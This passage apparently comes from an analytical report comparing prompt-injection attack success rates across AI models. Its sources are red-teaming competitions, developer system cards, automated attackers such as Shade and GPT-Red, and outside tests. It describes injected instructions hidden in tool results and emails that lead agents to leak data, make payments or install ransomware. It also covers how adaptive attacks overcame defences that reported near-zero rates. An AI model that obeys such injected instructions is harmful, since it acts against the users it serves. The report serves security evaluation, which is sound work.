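An informal experiment suggests that the task is much harder for an outsider. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it leak a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and the secret never leaked. If the emails were independent attempts, the success rate would be below about 0.05%, a tenth of the rate for Opus 4.5 in the Arena.

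The comparison is loose. The assistant ran on a newer model, had instructions to ignore such requests and not to reply to emails, and worked out after about 500 messages that it was probably part of a security exercise. It was also tested in only one scenario, and even well-informed attackers failed to break Opus 4.5 in 24 of the Arena's 37 scenarios.

### Why the two competitions don't give a trend

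The best models' attack success rates in the two competitions are not directly comparable, because the Arena counted only harmful actions that passed a concealment test, and the spring 2025 competition had no such test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking had a rate of 1.47% in the spring, and Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% at the end of the year, about two thirds lower. If the Arena had counted every harmful action, the rate for Opus 4.5 would have been around 2%, which is higher than the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

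Neither comparison is sound. The 2025 rates mix direct and indirect attacks, and the direct ones could run over several messages. The Arena added coding and computer use, used new scenarios and tested entirely different models. The prizes and participants also changed. The competitions had no model or scenario in common, so the effect of better models can't be separated from the effect of a harder test. Replaying the same attacks on an old and a new model, as the organisers did with Gemini, measures progress better, as long as the result isn't taken as a success rate for live attackers.

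### The 2026 rounds and IPI Black

Gray Swan planned to repeat the Arena every quarter, with new scenarios and current models, but has run it more often. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection, whose model took part, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August.

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan launched its largest competition so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black (IPI Black). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection sponsored the competition, which offered $300,000 in prizes, more than seven times the original Arena's total. New scenarios were to appear each week until 2 November, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

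IPI Black also had different targets. Reflection describes it as a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses, the software developers use to run a model and its tools. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that everything on the public Arena is a "guardrailed version" of a model. If those guardrails include the filters that the 2025 organisers asked vendors to switch off, IPI Black's success rates will measure whole products, and a lower rate than in 2025 won't necessarily mean a more robust model.

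The attackers may be changing as well. Fredrikson said that setting up these attacks now takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are able and willing to do it. This could partly explain a fall in success rates, if there are fewer skilled attackers, or a rise, if casual participants who rarely succeeded have dropped out.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results for Hazard Hunt, a competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This range is similar to the Arena's, but the tracker's summary doesn't identify the attacks as prompt injections, so the figures shouldn't be used as injection rates.

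## Rates reported by developers and outside testers

Developers usually compare successive models on a fixed attack set. Anthropic used the ART benchmark, which came from the spring 2025 competition, until its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases and it could no longer use the results to distinguish between them. It had replaced ART with Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark by July 2026, when it published the Claude Opus 5 system card.

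### Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark

The version of the benchmark in the Opus 5 card has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The attacks came from a Gray Swan competition, and the benchmark includes only those that transferred well between models. The attacker's goal is always an irreversible action, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making a payment.

The table gives attack success rates within 15 attempts. Its last column comes from the later card for Claude Fable 5.1, which uses an enlarged benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

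| Model | 28 scenarios | 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% | – |
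| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% | – |

An average of 2.0% over 28 scenarios is equivalent to about half a scenario. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is about a sixth of a scenario, too small to rank them, although Anthropic calls Opus 5 the most robust model in the test. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about five scenarios, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

The same Opus 5 model had a rate of 2.0% on the original 28 scenarios and 4.8% on the enlarged benchmark, which added nine. If its average on the original scenarios did not change, the new ones averaged about 13.5%. The rate for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose injection results Anthropic treats as interchangeable, rose similarly, from 2.6% to 6.5%. The new scenarios are therefore probably harder, and the higher rate for Opus 5 does not mean it became more vulnerable.

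Anthropic also changed the test conditions between the two cards by requiring outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on. When a classifier flags a request as possible cyberattack work, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead of the newer model. This substitution seems to have had little effect on this benchmark. Anthropic counted one successful attack in 1,653 runs that an older model answered for Fable 5.1, and four in the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

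Fable 5.1's score is based on only those five successes. Even if the runs were independent, five successes in about 7,100 would be consistent with a true single-attempt rate anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%. Attacks succeeded most often in computer use, at 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to injection than Opus 5, and in its system card Anthropic rates it similar or better on every injection test reported. The card mentions an exception, which Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies as text that users paste in themselves. This text doesn't fit clearly into either type of attack, because a stranger writes it but the user delivers it. A benchmark that hides every attack in tool results would miss this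 weakness. The cheaper Haiku 5.5 also improved a lot, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

### Attackers trained on the test scenarios

Anthropic supplements the fixed set with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which makes 200 attempts on each coding or computer-use scenario. For browsers, Anthropic uses attacks by professional red-teamers, people paid to attack systems, with ten attempts per scenario. These are the results from the Opus 5 card with extended thinking on:

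| Test | Attempts | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8,000 | 7.03% (23 of 40 scenarios) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 2,800 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 1,290 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

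In coding, the success rate per attempt fell by more than 90% from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 23 to 13. The safeguards in the first two rows are probes, which are classifiers that inspect what the agent's tools return and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The probes helped less in computer use, where attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in eight scenarios with probes and seven without.

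Gray Swan trained the coding attacker on these same 40 scenarios but against earlier models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones, so its attacks were tuned to the tasks but not to Opus 5. Gray Swan also trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on Opus 5, and at least once in every scenario. Probes reduced the rate to 18.21%, but at least one attack still succeeded in every scenario.

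Some of that increase could come from requests that Opus 4.8 answered, but Anthropic confirms that attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic regards the stronger Shade as a stress test rather than a forecast, because real attackers usually don't know how the target is set up and each extra attempt makes detection more likely. That's a reasonable defence of the model, but the same unrealistic advantages applied to the earlier 0.56%, which is a reason not to treat that figure as a forecast either.

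The switch to an older model affects the results far more in the coding tests. With the original Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the valid requests sent to Fable 5.1. The attack success rate recorded for Fable 5.1 was 9.26%, compared with 2.68% for Opus 5 in the same round, but no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the test with the stronger Shade, no attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests it answered itself.

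This is encouraging, but the classifiers had already removed the requests that looked most like cyberattack work, and the remaining ones may have been easier to resist. The 9.26% rate reflects what a user of Fable 5.1 would have faced in these scenarios, but it provides very little evidence about how well the model resists attacks on its own.

Gray Swan also found that runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models in its earlier tests had used thinking, because a default setting had changed. After the correction, the reported attack success rate for Opus 5 without thinking in computer use rose from 0.39% to 3.57%. Switching to older models can't easily explain the increase, because the rate with thinking fell from 0.54% to 0.18% over the same period.

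### The browser results

The 31.5% in VentureBeat's headline is the success rate per attempt for attacks on Opus 4.8, or about 406 successes in 1,290 attempts (ten in each of 129 environments). At least one attack worked in 81 environments, or 63%. Turning thinking off lowered the rate per attempt to 17.8%, but in coding it raised the rate from 7.03% to 17.44%.

Mythos 5's results varied even more from one kind of task to another. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that the model had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. But in the browser test without safeguards, attacks on it succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, which did worse on the IPI benchmark.

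Anthropic's headline result for Opus 5 was zero successful attacks in 129 environments with auto mode on. Auto mode is Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards and combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. Without any safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 environments. Anthropic didn't report results for Claude Cowork, the product in the test, with auto mode off. Cowork still runs the probes in that setup, so neither result applies to it.

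The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* overstates the evidence. Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of browser tasks, zero successes would be compatible with attacks working in up to about 2.3% of such tasks. More importantly, Anthropic says in the Fable 5.1 card that its browser test uses attacks first developed against Opus 4.7. If the July version did too, nobody had adapted the attacks to Opus 5 or to auto mode. In the later round, on 110 environments, one attack aimed at Fable 5 got through auto mode in a session that Opus 4.8 had taken over.

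A commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode, with 72 scenarios run ten times each, found an attack success rate of 0.00%. However, *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the researcher Johann Rehberger then reached roughly 60% to 80% in a small sample.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, and got success rates above 90% against most of the defences. A near-zero rate therefore means little until someone has tried hard to beat that particular defence. The researchers didn't test auto mode, so their result doesn't show that it would fail. Anthropic cites the paper in both cards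 when it warns against relying on fixed attack sets.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 system card in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, the flagship model, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra, and 2.94% against Luna, the fastest. Gray Swan's benchmark ranked the models in the opposite order, with attacks succeeding more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol. The two tests used different measures, and the August update may have covered slightly different versions of the models, so both rankings could be correct.

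Direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol only about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so this rate shows how well Sol resists an attacker it was trained against. This training may still have had wider benefits. The Hacker News (2026) reports that direct attacks using fake model reasoning, which an early version of GPT-Red discovered, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

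Many of OpenAI's other figures are scores where higher is better, not success rates. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives robustness scores of 97.13% against indirect attacks and 99.99% against direct ones. NeuralTrust lists 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol when it calls functions and 1.000 when it uses connectors, which link it to outside services. If a score is the share of attacks that failed, 97.13% corresponds to a success rate of 2.87%, and 0.910 to 9%, but this conversion doesn't work if the score averages tests of different sizes or gives partial credit. The 2.87% shows an improvement on the 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol only if OpenAI used the same attacks for both.

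OpenAI describes several of its indirect prompt injection benchmarks as saturated, with accuracy above 97%. But a model with accuracy that high can still be insecure, because attackers can try repeatedly. On Gray Swan's benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.9% of single attempts, but attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time.

Google has published fewer comparable figures. VentureBeat found that the Gemini 3 model card reported improvements relative to earlier models, without absolute success rates for different kinds of task or for repeated attempts. Relative improvements can't be converted into success rates without a starting rate, since a halving could be from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%. VentureBeat also noted that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.2 had benchmark scores but no breakdown by type of task.

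### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, an outside test from November 2026, ranks developers differently. It gives agents long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data, installing ransomware and tampering with systems. PromptArmor generates the attacks automatically, modelling them on real attack chains that its researchers have found.

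The success rates are 2.4% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. Claude Fable 5.2 did worse here than the Google and OpenAI models, although every Claude model did better than every rival on the IPI benchmark. These models are newer, so the change could reflect progress by Google and OpenAI, but it could equally come from the different tasks and attacks.

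PromptArmor sells security services and has a commercial interest in high success rates. It advertises the highest rates on frontier models from every provider and the only known successes against Gemini 4 Carbon. A test designed to find attacks that work will also tend to produce high rates. But this bias applies to every model, so it affects how high the rates are overall more than how the models rank, and it can't explain the difference between 2.4% and 91.4%.

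### Shared attacks and missing safeguards

After the 2025 Arena, the organisers gave each developer the attack data for its own models. Training on this data makes a developer's next model safer, but the model may then do better on Gray Swan's benchmark than it would against unfamiliar attacks.

Anthropic states that its models never see the browser environments during training, but it gives no such assurance in its description of the IPI benchmark. Models that participants attacked in the competitions tend to do worse on the benchmark because people tailored the attacks to them. For this reason, Anthropic warned in the Opus 5 card that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result wasn't comparable, and it left all such models out of the Fable 5.1 card. Leaving them out is fairer to those models, but it doesn't address the advantage a successor may gain from training on the attacks.

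The objection is probably partly right, but it doesn't easily explain Claude's lead. OpenAI also had models in the Arena, received the attacks on them, and tested GPT-Red on a replica of the Arena. Yet attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol were ten times as likely to succeed within 15 attempts as attacks on Opus 5. Training on familiar attacks could explain why Opus 5 had a low rate on the benchmark but a rate of 90.93% against the stronger Shade. However, Gray Swan trained that attacker on the test scenarios, and it might have done just as well against a model that had never seen a competition attack. A cleaner test would use new scenarios and attacks that people wrote after the model finished training.

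Another complaint is that rivals' models may be tested without their usual safeguards. In the July comparison, Claude models also ran without additional safeguards, while the others ran on their public endpoints, which Anthropic says may or may not include some. If anything, this put Claude at a disadvantage. In the later round, Claude had its standard blocking classifiers on but no injection-specific protection. Gray Swan ran those tests, so Anthropic gives only its "understanding" of the rivals' setup. The complaint is stronger when someone uses these rates to choose between finished products. OpenAI or Google may add protections to its own agents that are missing from the endpoints it offers developers, as Anthropic adds probes and auto mode to Cowork, and the benchmark tests none of those combinations.
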